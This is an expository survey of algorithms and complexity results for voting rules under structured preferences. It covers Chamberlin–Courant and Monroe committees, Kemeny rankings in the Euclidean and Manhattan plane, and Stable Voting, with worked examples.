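| 4 | bcade | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | cdbea | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 11 | decba | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 14 | edcba | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 12 |

The majority order starts with c and d, and the committee {c, d} scores 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 4. The committee {b, d} is better, with 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3.

Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2014), in *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation*, find the best committee by dynamic programming, which means filling in a table of answers to smaller problems and using them to solve larger ones. Number the candidates x₁, x₂, …, x_m from left to right, and let r(v, x) be the points that voter v gives to x. Let z(i, j) be the lowest score of any committee that has j members and whose rightmost member is xᵢ. With one seat, z(i, 1) is the total of xᵢ's column.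 With more seats,

z(i, j) = minimum over p < i of [z(p, j − 1) − d(p, i)],

where d(p, i) = sum over all voters v of max(0, r(v, x_p) − r(v, xᵢ)).

Here x_p is the committee member just to the left of xᵢ, and p must be at least j − 1 to leave room for the other members. The quantity d(p, i) is the number of points the voters save when xᵢ joins the committee.

For example, the best pair with d on the right is b and d. Adding d to b saves 1 point for the voter at 8, 3 for the voter at 11 and 2 for the voter at 14, so the score falls from 9 to 3. Adding d to a gives 14 − 10 = 4, and adding it to c gives 7 − 3 = 4, so the entry for d with two seats is 3. The other entries are computed the same way.

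| Seats | Rightmost member a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | – | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | – | – | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The lowest entry for two seats is 3, and it came from adding d to b, so {b, d} is the best committee. Computing the third row requires only the second row and the savings. For instance, adding e to the best pair that ends in d gives 3 − 1 = 2. With three seats, 2 is the lowest possible score, and several committees reach it.

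The formula for d(p, i) can ignore all committee members to the left of x_p because preferences are single-peaked. A voter who prefers xᵢ to x_p must also prefer x_p to everyone further left, since otherwise she would like some candidate on each side of x_p better than x_p, and her preferences would have two peaks. So x_p represented her before xᵢ was added, and she saves the difference in points between the two. A voter who does not prefer xᵢ to x_p already had a representative she likes at least as much as xᵢ, so she keeps that representative and saves nothing. Without single-peaked preferences, the saving could depend on the whole committee. For example, if a voter's ranking is acb, adding c to {a, b} saves her nothing, since a already represents her, but the formula would give a saving of one point if b were x_p.

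The algorithm's running time is proportional to nm². With 100 candidates and 10 seats, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible committees, but the algorithm computes only 4,950 savings, each in one pass through the voters, then does fewer than 100,000 subtractions. It works for any scoring method that never gives fewer points to a lower choice. Unlike the Kemeny and Young calculations, it needs the order of the candidates, which a computer can recover from the rankings in linear time. *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* (2022) gives a faster algorithm whose running time is almost optimal.

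The egalitarian version is simpler. If no voter may have a score above 1, each voter accepts only her top two candidates, who are neighbours on the line. In the example, the acceptable pairs are ab, bc, cd, de and de. The committee must include a or b, and b is the better choice because it also satisfies the second voter. The next unsatisfied voter accepts c or d, and d also satisfies the last two, so two seats are enough. In general, Betzler and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly finds the unsatisfied voter whose stretch of acceptable candidates ends furthest to the left, and elects the rightmost candidate in that stretch. Any other choice from the stretch would be further left and could not satisfy more of the remaining voters.

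Skowron, Faliszewski and colleagues (2013) showed in *The Complexity of Fully Proportional Representation for Single-Crossing Electorates* that, in single-crossing profiles, each member of an optimal committee can represent a continuous block of voters. If x represented two voters and y represented someone between them, the preference between x and y would switch twice, but single-crossing profiles allow only one switch. The blocks also follow the order in which the first voter ranks the committee members. Their algorithm goes through the candidates in that order. For each candidate, it tries every starting point for the last block and looks up the best way to represent the earlier voters with one fewer seat. This works for both the utilitarian and the egalitarian versions of the problem.

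Single-peaked preferences alone do not guarantee such blocks. Skowron and colleagues describe four voters whose favourites are a, b, c and d, in that order on the line. The second voter prefers d to a, while the third prefers a to d. The committee {a, d} represents the first and third voters through a, and the second and fourth through d. With enough other candidates beyond a and d, every committee whose members each represent a continuous block of voters is worse than this one.

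### Monroe's rule

Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, one member may represent half the electorate while others represent a single voter each. Monroe's rule, proposed in 1995, requires every member to represent the same number of voters, up to rounding. Suppose there are six seats and ten voters. Five voters rank a first, and the other five rank b, c, d, e and f first, one voter each. The Chamberlin–Courant rule elects these six candidates, and every voter is represented by their first choice. Under Monroe's rule no member may represent more than two voters, so at least three of a's supporters need another representative, whom they may rank near the bottom.

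Once the committee is known, a computer can find the best balanced assignment of voters to members in polynomial time. Choosing the committee is harder, because the points that a new member saves now depend on how many voters the other members already represent. In an optimal assignment, the voters represented by one member also need not be consecutive in the voter order, even in single-crossing profiles. In an example by Skowron and colleagues, four voters fill two seats, and all of them rank x first. The two middle voters rank y second, while each outer voter ranks ten other candidates between x and y. The best solution assigns x to the outer voters and y to the middle ones, for a total of 2 points. If each member had to represent consecutive voters, the lowest total would be 12.

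Skowron and colleagues proved that Monroe's rule is NP-hard for single-crossing profiles when it minimises the sum of Borda scores, the points used above. They converted an arbitrary election into a single-crossing one by adding two large sets of filler candidates, A and B, for each original candidate x. To lower x by two places in the next voter's ranking, they move two candidates from B ahead of x. To raise x by two places, they move two candidates from A behind it. Each filler passes x only once, so the profile stays single-crossing even though x can move up and down as it did in the original election. They also add voters to keep the fillers from affecting which original candidates win.

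For single-peaked profiles, Betzler and colleagues proved NP-hardness only for a specially designed scoring method that lets a voter give several candidates the same number of points. Under Borda scoring, a voter gives each candidate a different number of points, so the proof doesn't apply. Skowron and colleagues could not adapt their own construction to single-peaked preferences either. Elkind and colleagues listed the single-peaked case with Borda scores as an open problem in 2022, and it seems to remain unsolved.

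| Version of Monroe's rule | Single-peaked profiles | Single-crossing profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest sum of Borda scores | Open | NP-hard |
| Best score for the worst-off voter | Polynomial time | Open in general; polynomial time if every candidate is some voter's favourite |

When voters and candidates have actual positions on a line, winners under the egalitarian version of Monroe's rule are easy to compute. Neither hardness proof applies to the version that sums Borda scores, because one needs different scores and the other uses profiles that are not single-peaked.

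## How far the one-dimensional structure can be loosened

Some preference domains that are slightly less restrictive than the one-dimensional case still rule out majority cycles but no longer keep each voter's favourites next to each other. Others keep the favourites together but allow majority cycles.

### Trees

Suppose the candidates are possible hospital sites on a road network without loops, which is called a tree. A profile is single-peaked on a tree if each voter likes the candidates less and less along every path leading away from her favourite. Demange introduced this domain in 1982, and a line is the special case with only two ends. Elkind and colleagues suggest that trees could also describe political parties. The moderate parties may have a clear order from left to right, while nobody can say whether an environmental party is further left than a women's rights party. On a tree,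 both can be separate branches at the left end.

With an odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner always exists. To find one, start at any candidate and keep moving to a neighbour who beats the current candidate. A tree has no loops, so the walk must stop at a candidate c who beats every neighbour. Take any other candidate d, and let x be c's neighbour on the path to d. A majority prefers c to x, and each of these voters ranks the candidates beyond x even lower, so the same majority prefers c to d.

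With an even number of voters, the same reasoning shows that there is at least one weak Condorcet winner, so Young winners are as easy to find on any tree as on a line. For Dodgson's rule with an even number of voters, Elkind and colleagues list the question as open.

Majority preferences among the candidates other than the winner can form any pattern. On a star, where one central candidate is joined to all the others, a voter's top two candidates must be neighbours, so she ranks the centre first or second and can order the others freely. With ten candidates, a star allows 725,760 rankings, compared with 512 on a line.

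Peters, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Tree*, used this freedom to show that Kemeny rankings remain NP-hard to compute. If a new candidate x, whom every voter ranks first, is added to any profile, the new profile is single-peaked on a star with x at the centre. Every Kemeny ranking of the new profile starts with x, because moving x to the top removes disagreements and creates none. The rest of the ranking is a Kemeny ranking of the original profile. In the earlier seven-voter example, the best ranking changes from abc to xabc and still has 8 disagreements. A fast algorithm for stars could therefore be used to find Kemeny rankings for any profile. Whether Kemeny rankings are easy to compute on trees with few leaves (candidates with only one neighbour) is unknown.

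### Committees on trees

The egalitarian Chamberlin–Courant rule stays easy to compute on every tree. If no voter may score above a certain limit, each voter accepts a connected piece of the tree, and the committee must include someone from each piece. Peters and colleagues' algorithm removes one leaf at a time. If some voter accepts only that leaf, the algorithm elects it. Otherwise, everyone who accepts the leaf also accepts its neighbour, so the algorithm discards the leaf. For example, suppose a, b and c surround a centre x, and three voters accept {a}, {b, x} and {c, x}. The algorithm elects a, discards b and c, and then elects x.

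The utilitarian version is NP-hard, even with the usual scoring and a tree in which no two candidates are more than four steps apart. Peters and colleagues reduce from vertex cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some t points of a network touch all its edges. For a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3, the election has a central candidate a, whose neighbours are y₁, y₂, y₃ and 45 dummy candidates. Each yᵢ is also joined to another candidate, zᵢ.

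| Voters | Start of their ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 for each corner i | zᵢ, yᵢ, a |
| 15 for each corner i | yᵢ, zᵢ, a |
| 1 for each edge between corners i and j | a, yᵢ, yⱼ, then the 45 dummies |

The first group is large enough to force all three z's onto any good committee. The remaining seats go to y's, which stand for the chosen corners. With five seats, electing y₁ and y₂ adds 15 points from the voters who wanted y₃ and at most 2 points from each edge voter, for a total of at most 21. With four seats, the corresponding target is 36. Electing only y₁ leaves the edge between corners 2 and 3 uncovered. That edge's voter has no committee member among her first 48 candidates, so she alone adds at least 48 points. No four-seat committee meets the target, because no single corner touches all three edges.

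This construction needs a candidate *a* with many neighbours, so that any two *y*'s can directly follow *a* in a ranking, but on a line *a* has only two neighbours.

The problem is easy again on trees with few leaves. The dynamic programme for a line extends to these trees, working from the leaves towards a chosen root. At each committee member, it tries every possible set of next members further from the root, and every way of sharing the remaining seats among their branches. Such a set has at most one member per leaf, so the running time is polynomial in n, m^λ and k^λ, where λ is the number of leaves. Peters and colleagues also give a fast method for finding the tree with the fewest leaves that fits a profile.

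With the usual scoring, the problem is also easy on trees with few internal candidates (those that are not leaves). On a star, electing the centre ensures that no voter scores above 1, and the remaining seats should go to the other candidates with the most first places. The only other committee to check is the k candidates with the most first places. With some other scoring methods, the problem is hard even on a star.

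None of this hardness arises if the voters, rather than the candidates, form the tree. A profile is single-crossing on a tree if, for every pair of candidates, the voters who prefer one and the voters who prefer the other each form a connected piece of the tree. According to Elkind and colleagues, majority preference is then transitive for an odd number of voters, and both versions of the Chamberlin–Courant rule are easy to compute on every such tree, because each committee member can represent a connected piece.

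### Circles

In *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Circle*, Peters and Lackner (2020) arranged the candidates in a circle so that, for every r, each voter's top r candidates form an arc. This suits a vote on the time of a daily event, or on which edge of a city should get an airport. It also suits a vote on where to put a facility along a street when some residents want it nearby and others want it far away, if we join the two ends of the street to make a circle.

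Circles allow majority cycles, since the profile abc, bca, cab fits a circle of three candidates. They also allow every other pattern of majorities. Suppose five candidates are in the order a, b, c, d, e around the circle, and two voters have the rankings bacde and edacb. Both prefer a to c but disagree on every other pair, so together they add 2 to the margin of a over c and change no other margin. Peters and Lackner give such a pair of voters for any two candidates on any circle. They combine copies of these pairs, with one extra voter if the margins are odd, to reproduce the margins of any profile. The Kemeny ranking depends only on the margins, so it is as hard to find on a circle as in general.

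Young scores are still easy to compute. The candidates whom a voter prefers to candidate a form an arc that starts right next to a, on one side or the other. Among voters whose arcs start on the same side, each longer arc contains all the shorter ones, so it is best to remove the voters with the longest arcs first. The algorithm tries every combination of how many voters to remove from each side, which takes time proportional to mn². It also works on a line.

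### Why committees stay easy on a circle

The dynamic programme for committees starts at the left end of the line, and a circle has no left end. Peters (2016), in *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity*, had already found a different method for the line, and it extends to circles. It describes the best committee with an integer programme, which is a set of linear constraints on whole-number variables. Let y(c) be 1 if candidate c is elected and 0 otherwise. Let x(v, r) be 1 if voter v has a committee member among her top r candidates, and 0 otherwise. The programme is to

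maximise the sum of all x(v, r), subject to

- sum of all y(c) = k
- x(v, r) ≤ sum of y(c) over the top r candidates of v.

If there are five candidates and a voter's favorite committee member is her third choice, she adds 3 to the sum, 1 for each of r = 3, 4 and 5. She adds more if her favorite member is higher in her ranking, so the committee with the largest sum is the best one.

Integer programmes are NP-hard to solve in general. Allowing fractions turns them into linear programmes, which computers can solve in polynomial time, but the solution may elect half a candidate. For example, suppose three voters rank the candidates abc, bca and cab, and we want the smallest group that includes one of each voter's top two. The linear programme elects half of each candidate, for a total of one and a half, while the smallest real group has two members.

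| Voter | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bca | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cab | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Satisfying every voter takes two whole candidates, but half of each of the three candidates also works, for a total of only 1.5. The halves are the solution to the equations a + b = 1, b + c = 1 and a + c = 1. If a linear programme has a best solution, it has one at a corner of the region that the constraints allow, where some of the constraints hold exactly and can be solved as equations. Solving them involves dividing by their determinant, a number calculated from the table of coefficients. Here the determinant is 2, which is where the halves come from.

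A matrix is totally unimodular if every square matrix obtained by deleting some of its rows and columns has determinant 0, 1 or −1. The division then never produces a fraction, and the linear programme has a whole-number solution. A matrix of 0s and 1s is totally unimodular if its columns can be ordered so that the 1s in every row are consecutive. Single-peaked preferences guarantee this, because a voter's top r candidates are next to each other on the line. The row for the committee size is all 1s, so its 1s are also consecutive. The variables x(v, r) do not affect total unimodularity, because each appears in only one of the constraints above.

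On a circle, the 1s in a row may wrap around from the last column to the first, as they do for the voter cab. Peters and Lackner replace these rows using the committee size. Since a + b + c = k, the constraint a + c ≥ 1 is equivalent to b ≤ k − 1, which involves only the missing candidate. In general, the candidates missing from a row that wraps around are consecutive, so the new matrix is totally unimodular. The replacement does not change the set of solutions. The solution a = b = c = 1/2 disappears because its sum, 1.5, is not a possible committee size. For k = 1 the linear programme has no solution, and for k = 2 it has whole-number solutions.

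This method has a practical advantage over the dynamic programme because it doesn't require finding the order of the candidates first. Standard solvers begin by solving the problem with fractions allowed, so they finish at that step if the profile is single-peaked. On other profiles they keep searching, perhaps for a long time, but still return a correct answer.

The same idea works for Proportional Approval Voting, under which a committee earns 1 point for a voter's first approved member, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. Elkind and Lackner conjectured in 2015 that this rule stays NP-hard when each voter approves consecutive candidates on a line, but Peters's programme solves this case in polynomial time. The method does not extend to the known integer programmes for Dodgson's and Kemeny's rules, because their extra constraints destroy total unimodularity.

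### Group-separable preferences

Inada introduced group-separable preferences in 1964. In such a profile, every set of two or more candidates can be split into two blocks so that each voter ranks one block entirely above the other. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, voters ranking cities first choose between Europe and North America, then between regions within each continent, and so on. They may disagree at every step.

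As on a line, there is a ranking here that never goes against a majority. Each voter prefers one whole block to the other, so every pair with one candidate from each block has the same majority margin. One can therefore build the ranking by putting the majority's preferred block first and splitting each block again in the same way, down to single candidates. The result is a Kemeny ranking, and its first candidate is a weak Condorcet winner.

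However, there may be no single order of the candidates in which every voter's favourites are consecutive. Suppose there are five candidates, a to e, and the splits separate one at a time from the rest, first e, then d, c and b. At each split, a voter ranks the separated candidate either above or below all the remaining ones. A voter who puts e below, d above, c below and b above has the ranking dbace. Other choices can make any two candidates a voter's top two.

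That freedom is again enough to encode vertex cover. The candidates are the vertices of a graph, and each edge has a voter whose top two candidates are its endpoints. A committee of size k includes at least one of every voter's top two exactly when its members touch every edge. The egalitarian Chamberlin–Courant rule is therefore NP-hard, and so is the utilitarian version if each voter gives one point to a committee with at least one of her top two and none otherwise. Computing Young scores is also NP-hard, although Young winners are easy to find.

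The difficulty depends on how the splits are arranged. Faliszewski, Karpov and Obraztsova (2022) gave an algorithm for the utilitarian rule whose running time grows in proportion to 2^h, where h is the largest number of splits needed to isolate a candidate. With 64 candidates, h is 6 if every split divides its block in half (a "balanced" arrangement), and 2⁶ is 64. If each split removes a single candidate (a "caterpillar" arrangement), h is 63, and 2⁶³ is about 9 × 10¹⁸.

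In *Nearly Group-Separable Elections*, Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026) studied the minimum number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to make an election group-separable. Computing this number is NP-hard when the target is balanced or caterpillar group-separability, and for caterpillars it is hard even with four voters. The proof for caterpillars reduces the Kemeny problem to this one. If two voters in a caterpillar profile have the same two candidates at the bottom, but in opposite orders, they must rank all the other candidates identically. Finding the nearest caterpillar profile can therefore require making large parts of the rankings identical with as few swaps as possible, which amounts to finding a Kemeny ranking. The complexity for group-separable preferences in general is open.

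The number of swaps is still practical to compute when the number of candidates, m, is small. Faliszewski and colleagues found algorithms whose running time grows roughly as 2^m for caterpillars and 3^m for all group-separable preferences. In their experiments, which focused on eight candidates, many elections were quite close to a caterpillar profile. But converting an election to a caterpillar profile was often more likely to change the winner than converting it to a balanced one, even though it needed fewer swaps overall. Many voting problems also stay hard on caterpillar profiles, so being close to one does little to make them easier to compute.

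### Small departures from a line

Some profiles would be single-peaked if groups of similar candidates were treated as single candidates. Cornaz and co-authors defined single-peaked width in 2012 to measure how large these groups must be. The candidates in each group must be consecutive, in any order, in every voter's ranking, and the groups must be single-peaked. The width is the smallest possible size of the largest group. If the width is at most some fixed w, the Chamberlin–Courant rule is easy to compute, because the dynamic programme can move along the line one group at a time and try each group's subsets, of which there are at most 2^w.

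The computation also remains manageable if the profile becomes single-peaked after deleting a small number d of known candidates. For each of the 2^d subsets of these candidates, one can elect that subset and fill the remaining seats with the dynamic programme, counting only improvements on what each voter already has. Ten such candidates require 1,024 runs.

Exceptional voters increase the running time more than exceptional candidates do. An algorithm can try every choice of committee member to represent each of these voters, but with 100 candidates and ten such voters there are 100¹⁰ combinations. In the algorithms of Misra and co-authors (2017), the number of exceptional candidates affects only a factor multiplying a fixed polynomial, whereas the degree of the polynomial grows with the number of exceptional voters. The same holds for profiles that are nearly single-crossing.

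If every voter may depart from the line, even small departures can make the problem hard again. Misra and co-authors proved that the Chamberlin–Courant rule is NP-hard when voters may have up to three peaks along the line. Preferences that are single-peaked on a circle have at most two peaks when the circle is cut into a line, and the rule is easy to compute for them, but they are only some of the profiles with two peaks. For looser versions of single-crossing preferences, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer showed in 2022 that the rule is easy to compute if opinion on each pair of candidates switches at most twice along the order of voters. It is NP-hard if opinion may switch three times.

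In the following table, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time.

| Domain | Condorcet winner, odd number of voters | Kemeny ranking | Young's rule | Utilitarian Chamberlin–Courant | Egalitarian Chamberlin–Courant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates on a line | Always | Easy | Winners and scores easy | Easy | Easy |
| Candidates on a tree | Always | NP-hard | Winners easy | NP-hard; easy with few leaves | Easy |
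| Voters on a tree | Always | Easy for an odd number of voters | Winners easy | Easy | Easy |
| Candidates on a circle | Not always | NP-hard | Winners and scores easy | Easy | Easy |
| Group-separable | Always | Easy | Winners easy, scores NP-hard | NP-hard with top-two scoring; easy if balanced | NP-hard |

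## Kemeny rankings and majority contests in two dimensions

On a line, Kemeny rankings are easy to compute because majority preferences never form a cycle. But in *Weighted majority tournaments and Kemeny ranking with 2-dimensional Euclidean preferences*, Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2021) proved that with straight-line distance, voters with two-dimensional preferences can produce every combination of majority margins that unrestricted voters can. Kemeny rankings are therefore NP-hard to compute in two or more dimensions. The same is true with Manhattan and ℓ∞ distance. In all three cases, the problem stays NP-hard even when the input includes the position of every voter and candidate.

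### From rankings to arrows

Whatever ranking one chooses, each pair of candidates causes at least as many disagreements as there are voters on the smaller side of that contest. A ranking that goes against the majority adds the margin on top. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, writes the total as

disagreements = (sum of the smaller sides over all pairs) + (sum of the margins of the majorities that the ranking contradicts).

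The first sum is the same for every ranking. In the earlier seven-voter example (three abc, two bca, two cab), it is 7. The ranking abc contradicts only the majority for c over a, which adds 1, while bca contradicts the majority for a over b, which adds 3.

We can draw each majority contest as an arrow from the winner to the loser, labeled with the margin. If we delete the arrows that a ranking contradicts, the rest all point down the ranking, so they form no cycle. Conversely, if the remaining arrows form no cycle, some ranking agrees with all of them. Finding a Kemeny ranking therefore means breaking every cycle by deleting arrows with the smallest possible total margin. Computer scientists call this the feedback arc set problem (an arc is an arrow), and it is NP-hard even if all the margins are equal.

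Slater's rule, from 1961, chooses the rankings that contradict the fewest arrows, regardless of the margins. In the seven-voter example, abc, bca and cab each contradict one arrow, so all three are Slater rankings.

So far, this only shows how to turn a Kemeny problem into a feedback arc set problem. A hardness proof has to go the other way and turn any network of arrows into an election.

### The McGarvey–Debord theorem

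If k of n voters prefer b to a, the margin of a over b is n − 2k, so the margins in a profile are all even if n is even and all odd if n is odd. This is the only restriction on them. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that voters can produce any pattern of majority victories, and Bernard Debord extended this in 1987 to any set of margins that are all even or all odd.

McGarvey's method uses two voters for each arrow, as the earlier construction for preferences that are single-peaked on a circle does. With four candidates, for example, two voters with the rankings abcd and dcab add 2 to the margin of a over b and change no other margin.

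To prove that Kemeny rankings are hard to compute, one takes a network from the feedback arc set problem, treats its points as candidates, and adds two voters for each arrow, so the resulting election can have many voters. According to *Recognizing k-inducible Digraphs is NP-complete* (2026), three voters can produce every pattern of majority victories without ties among seven candidates, but not every such pattern among eight. Deciding whether k voters can produce a given pattern is NP-complete for every fixed k of at least 3.

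The proof carries over to any preference domain that has room for suitable pairs of voters.

### Candidates on a circle

In the Euclidean plane, Escoffier and colleagues start their construction by placing all the candidates on a circle. The centre is equally far from all of them, so every bisector passes through it. Each bisector is a straight line, so it crosses the circle at two opposite points.

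Two voters at opposite points of the circle are on different sides of every bisector that does not run through them. They disagree on every pair of candidates, so their rankings are the reverse of each other.

Suppose we want a to beat b. The bisector of a and b crosses the circle at two points. We place one voter next to each point, shifted slightly to a's side of the bisector, so both voters prefer a to b. If the shift is small enough, neither voter crosses any other bisector, so the two remain on opposite sides of every other bisector and disagree on every other pair. These two voters have the same effect on the margins as McGarvey's two voters.

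This requires a different bisector for every pair of candidates. The bisector of candidates at angles θ and φ is at angle (θ + φ)/2. If four candidates were at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 radians, the outer two and the inner two would share the bisector at 0.75, so changing one pair's margin would also affect the other's. Escoffier and colleagues avoid this by placing candidate i of m at 2^i/2^m radians. No two pairs of different powers of 2 have the same sum, so no two bisectors coincide, and a shift of 1/2^(m+1) is small enough.

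With three candidates, a is at 0.25 radians, b at 0.5 and c at 1, and the shift is 0.0625. The bisector of a and c meets the circle at 0.625 and π + 0.625. The first voter used to make c beat a is at 0.625 + 0.0625 = 0.6875. Distance along the circle gives the same order as straight-line distance, and this voter is 0.4375 along the circle from a, 0.1875 from b and 0.3125 from c, so the voter's ranking is bca.

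The second voter goes at π + 0.625 − 0.0625 = π + 0.5625. The candidates closest to the opposite point, 0.5625, are the furthest from the voter. Candidate b is 0.0625 from that point, a is 0.3125 and c is 0.4375, so the voter ranks the candidates cab. Both voters prefer c to a, and they disagree on the other two pairs.

Two more pairs of voters complete the cycle.

| Arrow | First voter at | Ranking | Second voter at | Ranking |
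|---|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 0.3125 | abc | π + 0.4375 | cab |
| b beats c | 0.6875 | bca | π + 0.8125 | abc |
| c beats a | 0.6875 | bca | π + 0.5625 | cab |

Each of the rankings abc, bca and cab appears twice, so each victory has a margin of 2. Adding a seventh voter at 0.3125 gives the seven-voter example, with margins of 3, 3 and 1.

### What the hard elections look like

Voters in this construction can have only m(m − 1) different rankings, because all m(m − 1)/2 bisectors pass through one point and divide the plane into m(m − 1) sectors. With 20 candidates, that is 380 of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. The Kemeny ranking may not be one of the 380. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) gives this as one reason the problem can be hard, since finding the best ranking among those that fit an embedding takes only polynomial time.

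The elections are also extremely close. Suppose there are 20 candidates and every contest should have a margin of 2. The construction uses two voters for each of the 190 contests, or 380 voters. In each contest, two voters agree and the other 378 split evenly, so the result is 191 to 189. Every possible ranking has between 35,910 and 36,290 disagreements with the voters, so even the worst ranking has at most about 1.1% more disagreements than the best. Finding the exact optimum in these elections is hard, but approximating it is easy.

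For unrestricted preferences, Madarasi (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* that finding the smallest number of disagreements is hard even when every contest is split two to one, so hardness does not depend on close contests. If the majority on every pair exceeds two thirds of the voters, there are no cycles and the problem is easy. The circle construction does not settle how large the majorities can be in a hard two-dimensional election.

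### The Manhattan square

Manhattan bisectors bend, so voters at opposite points need not have opposite rankings, and some of the profiles from the circle cannot be represented in the Manhattan plane. Suppose six candidates, numbered in order of their angles, form a cycle in which each beats the next and the sixth beats the first. The second voter for the arrow from 1 to 2 ranks candidate 2 last, the second voter for the arrow from 2 to 3 ranks candidate 3 last, and so on up to candidate 6. Five different candidates are therefore ranked last by at least one voter, but at most four can be in the Manhattan plane.

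For Manhattan distance, Escoffier and colleagues use a square with sides parallel to the axes. They place the candidates at different heights on the left and right sides, and the voters on the top and bottom sides. Between two candidates on the same side, voters at the top prefer the higher one and voters at the bottom prefer the lower one.

Given a candidate on the left and a candidate on the right, the top and bottom sides each have one point equally far from both. Voters to the left of such a point prefer the left candidate, and voters to its right prefer the right candidate. Placing a voter slightly to the left of each point makes the left candidate win.

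These two voters disagree on every other pair of candidates. Each pair's two equally distant points are opposite each other through the centre of the square, so if another pair's point is further right along the top, its other point is further left along the bottom. The top voter is then to the left of that pair's top point, and the bottom voter is to the right of its bottom point. The heights are powers of 2 to keep the points for different pairs apart.

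For example, take a square with sides of length 32, with a and b on the left side at heights 2 and 4, and c and d on the right side at heights 8 and 16. On the top and bottom edges, the points equally far from a and c are (13, 32) and (19, 0). For a to beat c, the two voters are placed half a unit to the left of these points. The voter at (12.5, 32) is at distance 42.5 from a, 40.5 from b, 43.5 from c and 35.5 from d, so this voter's ranking is dbac.

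| Arrow | Top voter at | Ranking | Bottom voter at | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a beats c | (12.5, 32) | dbac | (18.5, 0) | acbd |
| c beats b | (14.5, 32) | dcba | (18.5, 0) | acbd |
| b beats d | (9.5, 32) | bdac | (21.5, 0) | cabd |
| d beats a | (9.5, 32) | bdac | (23.5, 0) | cdab |

The candidates form a cycle in which a beats c, c beats b, b beats d and d beats a, each by 5 votes to 3. Candidates on the same side always tie, as a does with b and c does with d, because there are as many voters at the top as at the bottom. The square therefore produces only bipartite patterns, in which the candidates form two groups and no candidate beats another in the same group.

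A three-candidate cycle is not bipartite, so it cannot occur in the square, but it can occur in the Manhattan plane, as the earlier example with candidates at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0) showed. It seems to be unknown whether every combination of margins is possible in the Manhattan plane.

Bipartite patterns are enough to prove that Kemeny rankings are hard to compute. Any network becomes bipartite if each arrow from a to b is split by a new point x, giving one arrow from a to x and another from x to b. The old points form one group and the new points the other. Deleting either half of a split arrow breaks the same cycles as deleting the original, so the smallest number of deletions needed to break all cycles stays the same. All the arrows can have a margin of 2, so the proof also covers Slater's rule, provided that the rule ignores ties.

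Ties require an even number of voters. For Kemeny rankings, the Manhattan result extends to odd numbers by an argument that no paper seems to state. If every arrow has a very large margin, adding one voter changes the totals too little to affect how many arrows must be deleted. This argument fails for Slater's rule because the extra voter breaks every tie, and each new victory counts as much as an old one. In the Euclidean plane, Slater rankings are NP-hard to compute for odd numbers of voters too, because the circle can produce patterns without ties, and Alon proved in 2006 that the feedback arc set problem is NP-hard for those patterns.

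The ℓ∞ result follows from the Manhattan one, since the two distances allow the same profiles in the plane. Escoffier and colleagues give an explicit construction on a tilted square.

### Other rules that use only margins

For any profile, there is a two-dimensional Euclidean profile with the same pairwise margins. If the original has 1,000 voters and 20 candidates, the new one needs at most 190,000 voters. A rule that uses only the margins gives the same result for both, so its winner problem is as hard in the Euclidean plane as in general, even when the positions of the voters and candidates are given.

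Escoffier and colleagues state this principle but apply it only to Kemeny's and Slater's rules. Other results follow directly from it. Deciding whether a candidate comes first in some Kemeny ranking is Θ₂ᵖ-complete in general, so it remains so in the Euclidean plane. Even checking whether a proposed ranking is a Kemeny ranking remains hard there.

The principle also applies to these rules:

- A candidate belongs to the Banks set if she heads a group whose members the majority ranks without a cycle, and nobody outside the group beats all of its members. In a three-candidate cycle, a heads the group {a, b}, and c beats a but not b, so a belongs to the set. By symmetry, so do b and c. Deciding whether a candidate belongs is NP-complete.
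- The tournament equilibrium set has a recursive definition. To assess a candidate, one first applies the rule to the candidates who beat her. Deciding whether a candidate belongs is NP-hard.
- Ranked pairs goes through the majority victories from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the seven-voter example, it accepts a over b and b over c, rejects c over a, and elects a. In the six-voter example, all margins are equal, so the winner depends on the order in which one takes the victories. It is easy to find a winner for one order, but NP-complete to decide whether a given candidate wins for some order.

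In 2022, Elkind and colleagues listed the last problem as open for structured preferences. The circle construction shows that it remains NP-complete for two-dimensional Euclidean profiles.

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2022) proved a similar theorem in *Voting in Two-Crossing Elections* for two-crossing profiles, in which opinion on each pair of candidates switches at most twice along the order of voters. They list the same rules as NP-hard for these profiles. They also show that voters and candidates placed on a circle always have two-crossing preferences, so the profiles from the Euclidean construction are two-crossing. Those profiles are also single-peaked on a circle, because the candidates nearest to a voter form an arc. Young scores and Chamberlin–Courant committees are easy to compute for such profiles, so a proof that either is hard in the plane needs a different construction.

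### Stable Voting

Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit introduced Stable Voting, which a public website uses to run polls. A simpler version, Simple Stable Voting, lists all ordered pairs of candidates from the largest margin to the smallest, including negative margins. The winner is the candidate x in the first pair (x, y) where x would win if y dropped out.

In the seven-voter example, the list begins with (a, b) and (b, c), which both have a margin of 3. Neither pair decides the election, because c beats a when b is removed, and a beats b when c is removed. The next pair is (c, a), with a margin of 1, but b beats c when a is removed. The pair after that is (a, c), with a margin of −1. Since a beats b when c is removed, a wins. Stable Voting itself also requires that, for every z who beats x, a chain of victories leads from x to z, each with a margin at least as large as z's margin over x.

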